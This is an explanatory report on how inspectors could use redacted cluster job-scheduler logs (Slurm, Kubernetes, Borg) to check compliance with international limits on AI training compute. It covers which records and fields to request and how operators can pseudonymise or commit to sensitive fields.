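# Inspecting Cluster Job-Scheduler Logs Under Redaction

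## Scheduler logs and the inspector's problem

An AI data center houses thousands of specialised chips. Software called a scheduler decides which work runs on which chips and when, and logs those decisions. If governments agree on rules for AI, such as a limit on the size of a training run, each will want to check that the others are complying. The log is a natural thing to ask for because it already exists and lists how many chips each piece of work held and for how long. It also lists things the owner would rather keep private, such as who the customers are. Inspecting the log under redaction means the owner blanks out or recodes the sensitive entries, and the inspectors check what they can from the rest.

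Checks of this kind are called verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines the term as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It lists claims that could be verified, including the size and speed of the computing resources used to train and run a model. Scheduler logs are most useful for checking size.

### From cluster to log

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Heim and colleagues on what cloud companies could contribute to AI regulation, defines the basic terms. An accelerator is a chip designed to run AI work quickly, such as a GPU or a TPU. A node is a single computer, which may contain several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task. A data center is a facility that hosts one or more clusters and supplies what they need to operate. Because a data center can host several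 clusters, an inspector can know about the building without knowing about every cluster in it.

The arithmetic uses an invented cluster, the example facility, which has 2,048 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 16,384 accelerators. The inspection covers 30 days. The unit of account is the accelerator-hour, which is one hour of one accelerator's time, whether it is allocated, idle or out of service. Thirty days is 720 hours, so the facility has 16,384 × 720 = 11,796,480 accelerator-hours.

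Users can generally reach the compute nodes of a high-performance cluster only through a program that hands out processors and memory and decides when each job runs (Lublinsky et al., 2022, *A Kubernetes 'Bridge' operator between cloud and external resources*). Slurm, a widely known example for Linux clusters, manages the nodes, the queue of waiting jobs and advance reservations. Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing, does comparable work. The word "scheduler" covers both. A job is a unit of work submitted to the scheduler with a request for machines. Its allocation is the set of accelerators that the scheduler reserves for it, whether or not they are busy.

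Suppose a team at the example facility wants to train a language model on 4,096 accelerators, a quarter of the cluster, for about ten days. It submits a job that requests 512 nodes and specifies the script to run on them. The scheduler records the user, the account to charge, the request and the submission time, and queues the job. Six hours later, when 512 nodes are free, the scheduler reserves them, starts the script, and adds the start time and node names to the record.

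After 100 hours a node fails. Big jobs often end untidily: *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), an account of a cluster with thousands of GPUs, describes jobs that typically stall for a while before they crash, after which the system reschedules them automatically. Say the stall lasts an hour. The scheduler closes the record at 101 hours with a note of the failure, starts the job again on a slightly different set of 512 nodes, and closes a new record when training finishes 139 hours later. The log then contains these two entries:

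- 4,096 accelerators for 101 hours, or 413,696 accelerator-hours, ending in failure
- 4,096 accelerators for 139 hours, or 569,344 accelerator-hours, ending normally

Together the two entries come to 983,040 accelerator-hours, exactly a twelfth of the facility's month. An inspector with only the log would have to work out that they belong to one training run. The hour of stalling, in which 4,096 accelerator-hours produced nothing useful, looks like any other hour because the scheduler records only what it reserved. Unless the team gave the job a revealing name, neither entry shows that the job was training a language model.

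Slurm keeps details of every job in a database. MIT released a subset of the Slurm fields for the jobs on a university cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021). The dataset also contains performance measurements taken every ten seconds while jobs ran and readings of each node's health taken every five minutes. Unlike the scheduler's entries, which record who the machines were allocated to, these measurements describe what the machines were doing.

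### What the inspector wants to know

The operator runs the cluster, and the inspector checks the operator's claims about it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call them the Prover and the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The operator may be a company or a government, and the inspector may be a government body or a third party. Inspection starts from a declaration, which is the operator's statement of what it used the cluster for. The inspector then has to find out whether the declaration is correct and complete.

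The harder part is checking for large uses of the cluster that the operator did not declare. No single record can rule these out, so the operator has to account for so much of the cluster's time that too little is left for a violation.

Baker and colleagues set the threshold for "large" at what several thousand top-end AI chips could compute in a number of months. At the low end, 2,000 accelerators running for 60 days use 2,880,000 accelerator-hours. That is about 24 percent of the example facility's accelerator-hours for a month, and the whole facility could complete it in a little over a week. A hidden use of this size would leave a very large gap in one month's accounts. Spread evenly over six months, it would take up about 4 percent of each month, which an operator could much more easily pass off as repairs and idle time. The period an inspection covers therefore matters nearly as much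 as the detail in the log.

The operator will not reveal its customers, models, data or code, for security as well as commercial reasons. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that in some futures where states need verification, model weights and code will be among a government's most sensitive information, on a par with the location of its nuclear weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They regard this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some agreements.

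Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, the operator would submit declarations, including model weights, training data and code, through technology that lets an inspector run tests without seeing the contents. A scheduler log contains no weights or training data, so it is easier to hand over but much weaker as evidence of what the accelerators computed.

### Where a log fits among the subgoals of verification

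Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. The table lists what a scheduler log could contribute to each.

| Subgoal | What the inspector must establish | What a scheduler log could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses of computing power are declared accurately | A check on the size and timing of a declared run, but not on its content |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | Almost nothing |
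| 2A, "compute accounting" | There are no large, undeclared uses of declared clusters | A list of which jobs held which accelerators and when, to compare with the cluster's capacity |
| 2B | There are no large, undeclared clusters | Nothing |

Scheduler logs are most naturally used for compute accounting, a term with two meanings in the literature. *Governing Through the Cloud* uses it to mean estimating how much computation a customer consumed. The estimate is useful even without knowing what the customer ran, because the customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single workload within it. Scher and Thiergart use the term for a more ambitious process, in which a data center operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

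That argument depends on the word "unverified". A log entry shows that a declared job held 4,096 accelerators for 101 hours, but not that the accelerators spent those hours on the declared work. Even an honest-looking run can contain slack, as in an example from Scher and Thiergart: chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the task strictly requires, and an operator might use the difference for illicit computation. Subtracting logged hours from capacity will reveal accelerators that no entry explains, but detecting a false explanation requires evidence about the work itself, which belongs to subgoal 1A.

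Scheduler logs cannot reveal a cluster that the operator never declared, because that cluster has its own scheduler, or none, and leaves no trace in anyone else's records. Baker and colleagues allow for undeclared clusters inside known data centers as well as standalone ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes other ways to look for unauthorised sites, including satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes gathering evidence from the traffic between a data center and the outside world, also leaves undeclared computing resources out of its scope.

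Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating operator will choose whichever subgoal gives it the lowest chance of being caught, so an inspection regime is only about as good as its weakest part. If states cannot find hidden clusters, a flawless check of the declared ones will mostly lead a determined cheat to use hidden ones instead.

### Managed access

Managed access, a term from chemical weapons inspections, is inspection under agreed limits on what the inspector may see. An operator that refuses access to something must still offer another way to answer the inspector's question. At the example facility, the operator might refuse to name the customer behind a job. It could instead give each customer a pseudonym, a code that stays the same across records, so that the inspector can add up one customer's jobs without learning who the customer is. If the operator refuses that too and offers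 no substitute, the inspector should treat the hours those jobs used as unexplained.

### Three questions about a redacted log

A log raises three separate questions: whether the inspector can get the needed answer from it, whether it leaks secrets, and whether it is true. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. If the operator of the example facility disclosed only a total, say 11 million accelerator-hours allocated in the month, it would reveal very little, but the inspector could not tell one enormous job from ten thousand small ones. The complete log would show the difference but expose every customer. An operator could also invent a log, redact it correctly and present totals that balance exactly.

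Workload classification, the use of technical measurements to tell what kind of task a computer is running, illustrates the tension between usefulness and secrecy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers, trained on the MIT data, that reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. An inspector could use such a classifier to test whether a job was what the operator declared, but the operator would have to worry that utilisation measurements can reveal a model's design. The paper doubts that the accuracy would carry over to working clusters, because the researchers mostly produced the test workloads themselves and used few kinds of hardware. Still, removing names is clearly not enough to protect the operator's secrets when detailed measurements accompany the log.

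To check whether the log is true, the inspector needs something to compare it with. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for high-performance clusters, reports a suggestive test in which a node with no Slurm allocation drew an extra 130 watts for 240 minutes, and the system raised an alert that matched those minutes exactly. An inspector would want power use that no job explains to be flagged in this way, but the extra draw was an artificial fault on one node, and nobody was trying to disguise it. An inspector would also need readings that the operator could not doctor, which independent sensors are meant to provide. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes one such sensor, a facility power meter, which has so far been tried only on simulated data.

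### Who has proposed using such records

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that, for billing, providers already record the hardware each customer requests and the hours of use, and they judge these records highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter. In their scheme, the cloud company checks its customers. An inspection of the cloud company itself lacks the same assurance, because the company under inspection writes the records.

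Proposals for verifying an operator who isn't trusted require more than a scheduler log. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip use as highly feasible and less than a year away, but the registry they propose would hold everything needed to replicate a training run. They rate checking it by re-running parts of the work as only moderately feasible, with one to five years of development. Wasil and colleagues note that data center inspections will probably need chips that keep their own activity logs to detect unauthorised training runs, which is a reason to doubt that the scheduler's software alone can be relied on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on random samples from records that the operator has committed to in advance, with resource accounting as an additional defence.

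The closest match is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which proposes "compute provisioning audits" that draw on cluster allocation logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate the idea as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. They acknowledge that most of their mechanisms rely on documents that the inspected party could falsify. Their audits tie every record to a customer's identifier, so redaction would be an addition to the proposal.

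*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as currently deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It is less clear what inspectors could establish once inside. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which inspectors worked from redacted scheduler logs, so the method as a whole has no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

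## Choosing which records to request

The request has to name the records, the fields and the period. An inspector who asks only for "the scheduler log" leaves much of that choice to the operator. Schedulers differ in what they record and how long they keep it, and a default setting can make even an honest export omit a large part of a cluster's work.

### What Slurm stores

SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than 120 fields in *sacct*, its manual page for the command that prints Slurm's accounting records. Many fields record processor, memory and disk use, and some repeat one quantity in different units. The table shows the fields that matter most to an inspector, with invented entries for the first run of the example facility's training job. That run held 4,096 accelerators for 101 hours until a node failed.

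| Field | Invented entry | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | Which entries belong to one job; a requeued job keeps its number |
| SLUID | a code unique to this run | Which run of the job this is |
| Restarts | 0 | How often Slurm had already restarted the job |
| User | mlindqvist | Who submitted it |
| Account | cust-017 | Which customer or project it belongs to |
| JobName | nl-pretrain-v3 | Possibly its purpose, but the user can type anything |
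| Partition | train | Which pool of nodes it ran in |
| Submit | 2026-09-01, 02:00 | When the job joined the queue |
| Start | 2026-09-01, 08:00 | When the allocation began, here after six hours of waiting |
| End | 2026-09-05, 13:00 | When the allocation ended |
| Elapsed | 4 days, 5 hours | Duration of the run |
| Timelimit | 12 days | The longest the job was allowed to run |
| ReqTRES | 512 nodes, 4,096 GPUs | What the user asked for |
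| AllocTRES | 512 nodes, 4,096 GPUs, 65,536 processors | What the job received |
| NodeList | node[0513-1024] | Which machines it held, for comparison with other jobs and the inventory |
| Exclusive | NODE | That no other job shared those machines |
| Suspended | 0 | How long Slurm paused it |
| Reservation | none | Whether it used machines booked in advance |
| State | NODE_FAIL | Why the run ended |
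| FailedNode | node0700 | Which machine to look for in the repair records |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=512 pretrain.sh | The full command, which may contain revealing names |
| WorkDir | /projects/cust-017/nl-v3 | Where the job's files are, which is rarely the inspector's business |

Slurm keeps an entry for each job step beneath the job's main entry. A step is usually a separate launch of a program inside the allocation. If the training program had crashed and the team had relaunched it without giving up the nodes, the log would contain one job with two steps. The inspector can measure the job without the step entries, but they help explain a very large allocation whose purpose is in doubt.

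The most important number in the table, 4,096 GPUs, appears only if the site has configured Slurm to track GPUs. One site's configuration file, posted in the SchedMD support ticket *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, lists GPUs alongside processors and memory. Slurm also prints a resource's allocation as zero if the site has configured the resource so that jobs do not use it up. If the GPU count is missing or zero, the inspector can multiply the number of nodes by eight, provided that the job held whole nodes and the inventory confirms that each node has eight GPUs. A zero in the usage measurements may not mean zero usage, because the command also prints 0 when the system failed to collect a figure.

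Another of SchedMD's manual pages lists the fields of a stored job record that can be modified afterwards. These include comments and, more worryingly, the tracked resources, so an operator might be able to understate a job's size in the record without breaking into anything. The inspector should therefore ask for the database's own record of administrative changes, although the operator keeps that record too.

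### What a default export leaves out

By default, the command covers one cluster, starts at midnight of the current day and, for an ordinary user, normally shows only that user's jobs. When several records share a job number, it shows only the most recent, except for records left when a job was resized.

With that last default, the export would contain the training job's 139-hour run but omit its 101-hour run, because Slurm gave both runs the same number. The missing 413,696 accelerator-hours are 42 percent of the training job and 3.5 percent of the facility's month. An operator hiding 2,880,000 accelerator-hours over six months would need to hide 480,000 a month, so an innocent omission can be nearly as large as a month of the violation the inspector is looking for.

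For September, an administrator with full access could avoid these problems with:

`sacct --allusers --allclusters --duplicates --array --noconvert --starttime=2026-09-01 --endtime=2026-10-01`

The request would add the list of fields. The `--array` option matters because users often submit many similar tasks as a single job array, and without it Slurm may print a group of them on one line. A thousand tasks of eight accelerators each could then look like one small job, or like one job of 8,000 accelerators, even though the tasks started at different times and never communicated.

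Requeuing also resets a job's submission time, so the queueing history is complete only if the export includes every run. Slurm links a job's runs only when it requeued the job itself. If the team had resubmitted the job by hand, the second run would have a new job number, and the inspector would have to match the two runs by customer, size and timing.

One export is better than many small queries. SchedMD warns that too many requests at once can slow the accounting service or stop it responding, which would give an operator a fair reason to complain about the inspection.

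### Kubernetes and Borg

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes Slurm as widely used in supercomputer-style AI clusters and Kubernetes as increasingly common in virtualised environments. Inspectors can expect to find both, sometimes in the same building.

Kubernetes is designed to track what should be running now and is a poor archive. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run together on one node. A Job object runs pods until the work is finished, while a Deployment keeps a chosen number of pods running indefinitely. For each pod, Kubernetes records the requested accelerators, the node, the start time and the current status. When someone deletes the pod, this record is deleted too.

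The default retention periods are short. Kubernetes keeps events (brief notices, for example that a pod has been placed on a node) for one hour. It starts to remove finished pods when more than 12,500 have accumulated, and users can have a Job deleted automatically soon after it ends. Audit logs, which record who asked the system to do what, exist only if the operator has written a policy for them, and the operator decides how long to keep them. Queueing add-ons such as Kueue create an object for each piece of queued work that records its queue, requested resources and admission time. These records can also be lost unless something copies them elsewhere.

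An inspector who asks today can reasonably hope to get last month's Slurm records, but a Kubernetes operator has to start exporting pod and queue records before the inspection period begins, so that request has to be made earlier.

Kubernetes also divides the work differently, so the 4,096-accelerator training run would probably appear as 512 pods with eight accelerators each. The inspector needs the field that identifies each pod's owner, because without it the largest job in the facility looks like 512 small ones.

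Some companies have written their own schedulers, the best known being Google's Borg, an ancestor of Kubernetes. As Google described it in 2015, a Borg job consisted of tasks spread over many machines, and a separate store kept job submissions, task events and detailed resource use for each task. Google used that store for internal charging and capacity planning, among other things. Borg can also reserve part of a machine as an "alloc", which stays assigned even when nothing is running in it.

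*Governing Through the Cloud* cites publications from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba as evidence that large companies collect and study such data for their own purposes. Some of the data is public. But for an in-house system, an inspector has no public manual for the current version to check the export against. The operator would have to supply a dictionary of the export's fields, and the inspector would want to test the dictionary by submitting a small job and finding the resulting record.

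### What the scheduler does not record

The log does not show whether accelerators were busy, so an operator can explain a large allocation by saying that the machines sat idle. The companion records to request in that case are measurements of accelerator activity or power. These can reveal information about a model, so it is better to request them only for the disputed jobs.

Private schedulers are a bigger problem. A tenant (a customer sharing the facility) may rent whole machines for months and run its own Slurm or Kubernetes inside them. Suppose one tenant at the example facility rents 1,024 nodes for the month. The operator's log contains a single entry for 8,192 accelerators, or 5,898,240 accelerator-hours, which is half of the facility's total. That entry could cover thousands of small experiments or a training run twice the size of the 2,880,000 accelerator-hour threshold.

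Only the tenant's own scheduler log would distinguish these cases. Its entries break down the operator's entry, so adding the two logs would count every hour twice. If the tenant refuses to share the log, the operator could offer a map of the network. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that knowing whether two nodes can communicate helps show whether they could take part in the same workload. A map showing 1,024 nodes split into small, poorly connected groups would be evidence against one huge run, but it would not replace the log.

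Inference services, which answer users' requests with a finished model, look different from batch jobs. In Slurm, a job that is still running has an unknown end time and may have no time limit. On Kubernetes, a service may run for months while its pods come and go with demand. A service that uses 1,024 accelerators for half of each day and 256 for the other half holds 460,800 accelerator-hours over 30 days, but an inspector who saw only the peak would calculate 737,280. The records to request are the start and end times of every pod, or the history of how many copies of the service were running, with billing records as a check.

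Sharing can also make the totals too high. Slurm can suspend a job and release its processors to another one, so the two jobs' start-to-end periods overlap. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers may also divide single accelerators among several workloads. The inspector needs the suspension times, the sharing settings and the fraction of each accelerator that a job received.

Machines outside the scheduler's control leave no job records. If the operator withdrew 64 eight-accelerator nodes from Slurm and ran them by hand, the log would omit 512 accelerators, or 368,640 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. To find such gaps, an inspector can request a machine inventory with serial numbers and the dates on which each node joined or left each scheduler. Slurm keeps events for nodes that are down or drained (withdrawn from new work), but not for temporary states such as "draining". Reservations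 and repair tickets should explain the remaining gaps.

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so some downtime is to be expected. Replacement seems to be much rarer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the example facility would replace about six accelerators a month. Newer hardware under heavier use may need replacing more often, and many repairs do not involve replacing a chip, but an operator who reported 512 accelerators under repair for a whole month would need to explain why.

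### Old records

A violation spread over six months is visible only if six months of records survive. According to an older copy of Slurm's database manual, hosted by Debian, Slurm purges nothing unless the site sets an age limit. Busy sites set one because the database grows. Edmon (2022) posted the settings of a Harvard cluster to a Slurm mailing list in *SlurmDB Archive settings?*. The cluster removed jobs, steps, node events, reservations and administrative changes from the live database after six months and archived copies. An inspector who queried only the live database there would miss the older records.

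Slurm stores job scripts and the environments in which jobs ran only if a site chooses to. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (Ole, 2025), a user asked SchedMD for a way to delete scripts without deleting job records, and learned that one setting governed both. Version 26.05, released in 2026, lets sites purge them separately, according to Ole's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. An operator can now delete sensitive scripts and keep the job records for inspection, so secrecy about code is no longer a good reason for purging those records.

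If the job records no longer exist, billing records are the most likely substitute. They would show how much compute a customer rented, but usually not how the customer divided it into jobs.

### What cloud providers already hold

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts providers' data into five groups. Its findings about collection are as follows:

| Data | Examples | Collected in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
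| Customer | Name, billing address, IP addresses, access times | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes |
| Node | Accelerator activity, memory traffic | By some providers |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No; providers typically cannot keep or inspect it |

The billing group is the most valuable for inspecting job sizes, but its level of detail varies. Providers may bill for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in days or months. The bill for a monthly reservation is accurate but contains almost no information about jobs. The paper also found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so an inspector would have to learn each provider's system.

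The paper built its case study around Executive Order 14110, which required reports on large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The data has also changed, though less clearly. The spread of Kubernetes and shared accelerators makes "hardware requested" harder to define than it was for customers who rented whole machines.

Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits rely on much the same records. The provider would add up the accelerator-hours of each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it billed. This should catch careless omissions but is weaker against fraud, although a bill a customer has paid is harder to invent than a log entry. An operator that uses its own cluster may send no bills, and its internal charges are weaker evidence.

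### Who has to keep them

Existing record-keeping duties mostly concern the machines. Under US export rules, an approved data center operator, called a validated end user, can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Avellar and Grunewald report that these operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but that the general record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs. An inspector could use the inventory to find the total number of chips to account for, but would not learn from it which jobs ran on them.

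As of July 2026, export rules did not directly regulate cloud customers' remote access to chips, although the US Commerce Department can attach conditions to export licences. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate such access where national security or foreign policy is at stake.

In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson consider occasional snapshots inadequate for auditing AI data centers and call for automated records at each point where data is handled. Their main concerns are theft, misuse and the history of training data, and the draft does not require preserving scheduler records. It is also voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that a final version could be incorporated into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. The comment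 period closed on September 25, 2026. A short addition on keeping allocation records would fit the draft's emphasis on audit readiness.

One of Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bills would require data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report electricity, water, backup power and some land-use information each year, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The disclosures the firm lists include no job or scheduler records. It thinks Warner's bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

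The Warner bill would override confidentiality clauses that block its required disclosures, and this provision is still worth borrowing. An operator that has promised its tenants secrecy may need similar legal protection before it can hand over even a redacted log.

Because there is no general duty to keep these records, the agreement that authorises inspections would have to create one. It should require operators to stop purging relevant records as soon as it takes effect, and to keep them for longer than the period over which a violation could plausibly be spread.

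### A minimum request

For a first inspection of the example facility, the following records would be enough to begin the accounts. The operator could replace names with pseudonyms throughout.

1. Every job record for the period from every scheduler, including jobs that began earlier or are still running, with each restart and array task listed separately. The fields are job and run identifiers, restarts, user, account, partition, submission, start and end times, suspension time, requested and allocated resources, node list, sharing settings, reservation, state and failed node.
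2. For Kubernetes, the equivalent pod and queue records, exported continuously from before the period starts, with the owner of each pod.
3. An inventory of all nodes and accelerators, with the scheduler responsible for each and the dates of any change.
4. Node outages, reservations and repair records.
5. A list of tenants that rent whole machines, and the job records from their own schedulers. Hours for which a tenant supplies neither records nor an acceptable substitute count as unexplained.
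6. Billed or internally charged accelerator-hours for each customer.
7. The scheduler's settings for tracking and purging, its archives, and its record of administrative changes.

The inspector can wait to request job steps and measurements of accelerator activity until there is a question about a particular job. The inspector should not request scripts, environment settings, command lines or working directories at all, since they add little to a count of accelerator-hours and could reveal a lot about the customer's work.

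## Redacting the log field by field

The export now contains everything the inspector asked for, along with much that the operator would rather keep private. Redacting whole records would remove their accelerator-hours from the accounts. Redacting individual fields makes more sense, because the operator mostly wants to protect names and the inspector mostly needs numbers.

### Five treatments

The operator has five options for each value. The examples come from the first run of the example facility's training job.

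- Disclose: the operator hands over the true value, such as the 4,096 GPUs that the run held.
- Coarsen: the operator gives a less precise value. A submission time of 02:00 on September 1 becomes "September 1".
- Replace by a pseudonym: the account cust-017 becomes C-7f3a91e2 wherever it occurs.
- Withhold but commit: the operator keeps the value, such as the command line, and gives the inspector a commitment to it. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it. If the operator later shows the inspector the command line, the inspector can recompute the commitment and confirm that the text is the original.
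- Delete: the operator removes the value and leaves nothing in its place.

The inspector should not accept deleted fields. A commitment hides the command line as well as deletion does, so an honest operator gains almost no secrecy by deleting it, while the inspector loses any chance of checking it if the job later looks suspicious. A deleted entry can also look like one that was always empty. For example, a blank reservation field might mean that the job used no reserved machines, or that the operator deleted the reservation's name. Commitments also need little storage. At a typical size of 32 bytes each, commitments for three fields in each of 100,000 job records would take 9.6 megabytes.

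A reasonable argument for deletion is that someone can steal a value that still exists, or a court can demand it. But only the operator holds the original, and the agreement can allow the operator to destroy it once the inspection has closed, after which nobody can open the commitment.

Coarsening is harmless in some fields and damaging in others. Rounding start and end times to the nearest hour could misstate the length of a run by up to an hour, or 4,096 accelerator-hours for this job. A 20-minute job might be recorded as lasting zero hours or a full hour. Rounding the submission time has no effect on the accounts, because the job is not yet using any accelerators.

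### Names in unexpected places

Some fields contain whatever the user typed. The job name nl-pretrain-v3 suggests the third version of a language model. The working directory, /projects/cust-017/nl-v3, contains the customer's account name, so replacing the account field with a pseudonym doesn't hide the account unless the directory is redacted too. Command lines and comments can contain file names, model settings or a customer's name.

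Kubernetes has the same problem with labels, the short tags that users and programs attach to pods. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.sandbox.attribution* documents a tool that automatically tags each sandbox (an isolated space for running code) with its team, user, workload and run, partly by reading Slurm's job settings. On one of the platforms the tool supports, these tags become Kubernetes labels.

In *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein describe how Google prepared a scheduler log for publication in 2011. They advise removing free text or transforming it aggressively, since cleaning it properly takes a great deal of time. For file paths, they suggest splitting a path such as /usr/bin/scp into /usr, /usr/bin and /usr/bin/scp and encoding each part separately, so that readers can see that two files share a folder without learning its name. In its published job records, the Texas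 Advanced Computing Center (TACC) mapped each program's path to a code and put an asterisk beside the codes of programs it recognised, according to TACC's *Data Dictionary*.

An inspector counting accelerator-hours needs neither method for directories and command lines, because the account code already links a customer's jobs. The operator can withhold both fields and commit to them. The job name should have a pseudonym, which would help the inspector match two runs if a team resubmitted a failed job by hand.

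### Why a plain hash is not enough

The obvious way to make a pseudonym is to use a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function, such as SHA-256, backwards. The operator could hash "mlindqvist" and put the result in every record from that user.

Unfortunately, an inspector can run the function forwards:

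1. The inspector guesses that usernames consist of a first initial and a surname.
2. Combining 26 initials with a list of 100,000 surnames gives 2.6 million candidates.
3. The inspector hashes every candidate. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second finishes in under three seconds.
4. The inspector looks up the codes from the log among the results, and finds that one of them belongs to mlindqvist.

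Customer accounts are even easier, since there are only 1,000 possibilities from cust-000 to cust-999.

Shortening the codes helps very little. In Microsoft Research's *philly-traces*, a published log from the company's Philly clusters, each user appears as a six-character code such as ce2f4c. Microsoft describes the code as a hash of the user's ID and doesn't mention a key. About 16.8 million such codes are possible. If an operator made them with a plain hash, the attacker's 2.6 million candidates would produce a false match for only about one code in seven. Short codes also cause a problem for the accounts, because among 10,000 users about three pairs would share a code, and the inspector would mistake each pair for one person.

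A keyed hash prevents the guessing attack. The operator generates a long random number, called the key, and the hash function mixes it with the name to produce the code. The inspector can still list 2.6 million usernames but cannot compute their codes without the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. The standard method is HMAC-SHA256, which Google used for the text fields in its 2011 log.

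Commitments need similar protection, because an inspector could otherwise guess a likely job name and check it against the commitment. The operator mixes a fresh random number into each commitment and reveals that number only when it reveals the value.

Reiss and colleagues derived a separate key for each type of field from a single master key, so a reader cannot tell when a job and a user have the same name. But fields that the inspector has to compare need a shared key. Argonne National Laboratory used the same key for machine names in two tables of its published logs from the Chameleon research cloud so that readers could join the tables. At the example facility, a node needs the same code in the job records, the inventory and the repair records.

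For a small set of names that the operator knows in advance, a shuffled list works as well as a keyed hash. The operator puts the 2,048 nodes in random order, numbers them, and keeps the list secret. If the codes followed the original order, an inspector who identified one node could work out its neighbours. But shuffling also hides which nodes are close together on the network, so the operator may need to add a code for each network group.

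### Who holds the key

The operator has to hold the key, because an inspector who had it could use it to repeat the guessing attack. A neutral third party could hold it instead, but would have to see the names to encode them, which many operators would find no better.

An operator with sole control of the key can make one customer look like two by changing the key halfway through the month. The inspector should therefore ask for a commitment to the key before the period begins, so that a later check of the redacted copy can show whether the operator used that key throughout. The operator also has to keep the key until the inspection closes, because without either the key or a list of codes, it could not reliably identify the customer behind a particular code.

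### How long a pseudonym should last

Suppose cust-017 spreads a prohibited run of 2,880,000 accelerator-hours evenly over six months. If its code stays the same throughout, the inspector can add up the records. If the operator changes the key every month, the inspector sees six apparently different customers, none of which used enough to break the limit. Codes that change too often also make it easier to disguise one large run as many small jobs.

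But the records that reveal the total also show when the customer arrived, how fast its use grew, whether its staff work weekends, and perhaps when it is preparing a release. A single slip, such as a job that the inspector can connect to a public announcement, would identify the customer across the whole history, or for only one month if the codes change monthly.

The inspector has a stronger need to link jobs by customer account, so each account's code should stay the same for as long as the operator has to keep the records. An operator with several facilities should use the same code for a customer at all of them. User codes can change every month because the account code already links the jobs.

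As a compromise for small customers, the operator could change all account codes monthly but link the codes of any customer that used more than 100,000 accelerator-hours in a month. At most 117 customers could exceed that threshold at the example facility in any one month, and a customer that stayed below it would need more than two years to reach 2,880,000 accelerator-hours. This compromise is untested and, like a permanent code, would fail against a customer that registered under several names.

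### What published logs hid and kept

For years, companies and research centers have released redacted scheduler logs, usually called traces, to help researchers design better schedulers. They too have had to hide names while keeping the records useful.

Google's first trace covered seven hours and had no job or task names, according to Google's *cluster data* page. The 2011 trace, which covered 29 days and about 11,000 computers, replaced the names with pseudonyms. Google standardised the job names before hashing them, so that a job kept the same pseudonym when someone ran it again. Microsoft encoded the identifiers of users and of the "virtual clusters" assigned to different groups, and replaced machine addresses with labels such as m47.

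Alibaba's *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), from a cluster with more than 6,500 GPUs, replaces the names of jobs, users and machines with codes. Alibaba also added a group tag, a code shared by jobs with similar scripts, settings and data sources. An inspector might find such a tag more useful than an encoded job name, because changing the name would not change the tag. But the operator would compute the tags, so the inspector would want to check a few against the withheld command lines. About 9 percent of the entries also reveal the type of work through a label such as "bert", the name of a well-known language model.

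The companies differed in how much they disclosed about their hardware. Google rescaled its figures so that the largest machine had a capacity of 1, because true sizes could help competitors and suppliers. Microsoft and Alibaba published actual GPU counts, although Alibaba grouped several older models under "MISC". *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists the nodes, GPUs and chip generations in each of four clusters in Helios, a data center of the Chinese company SenseTime.

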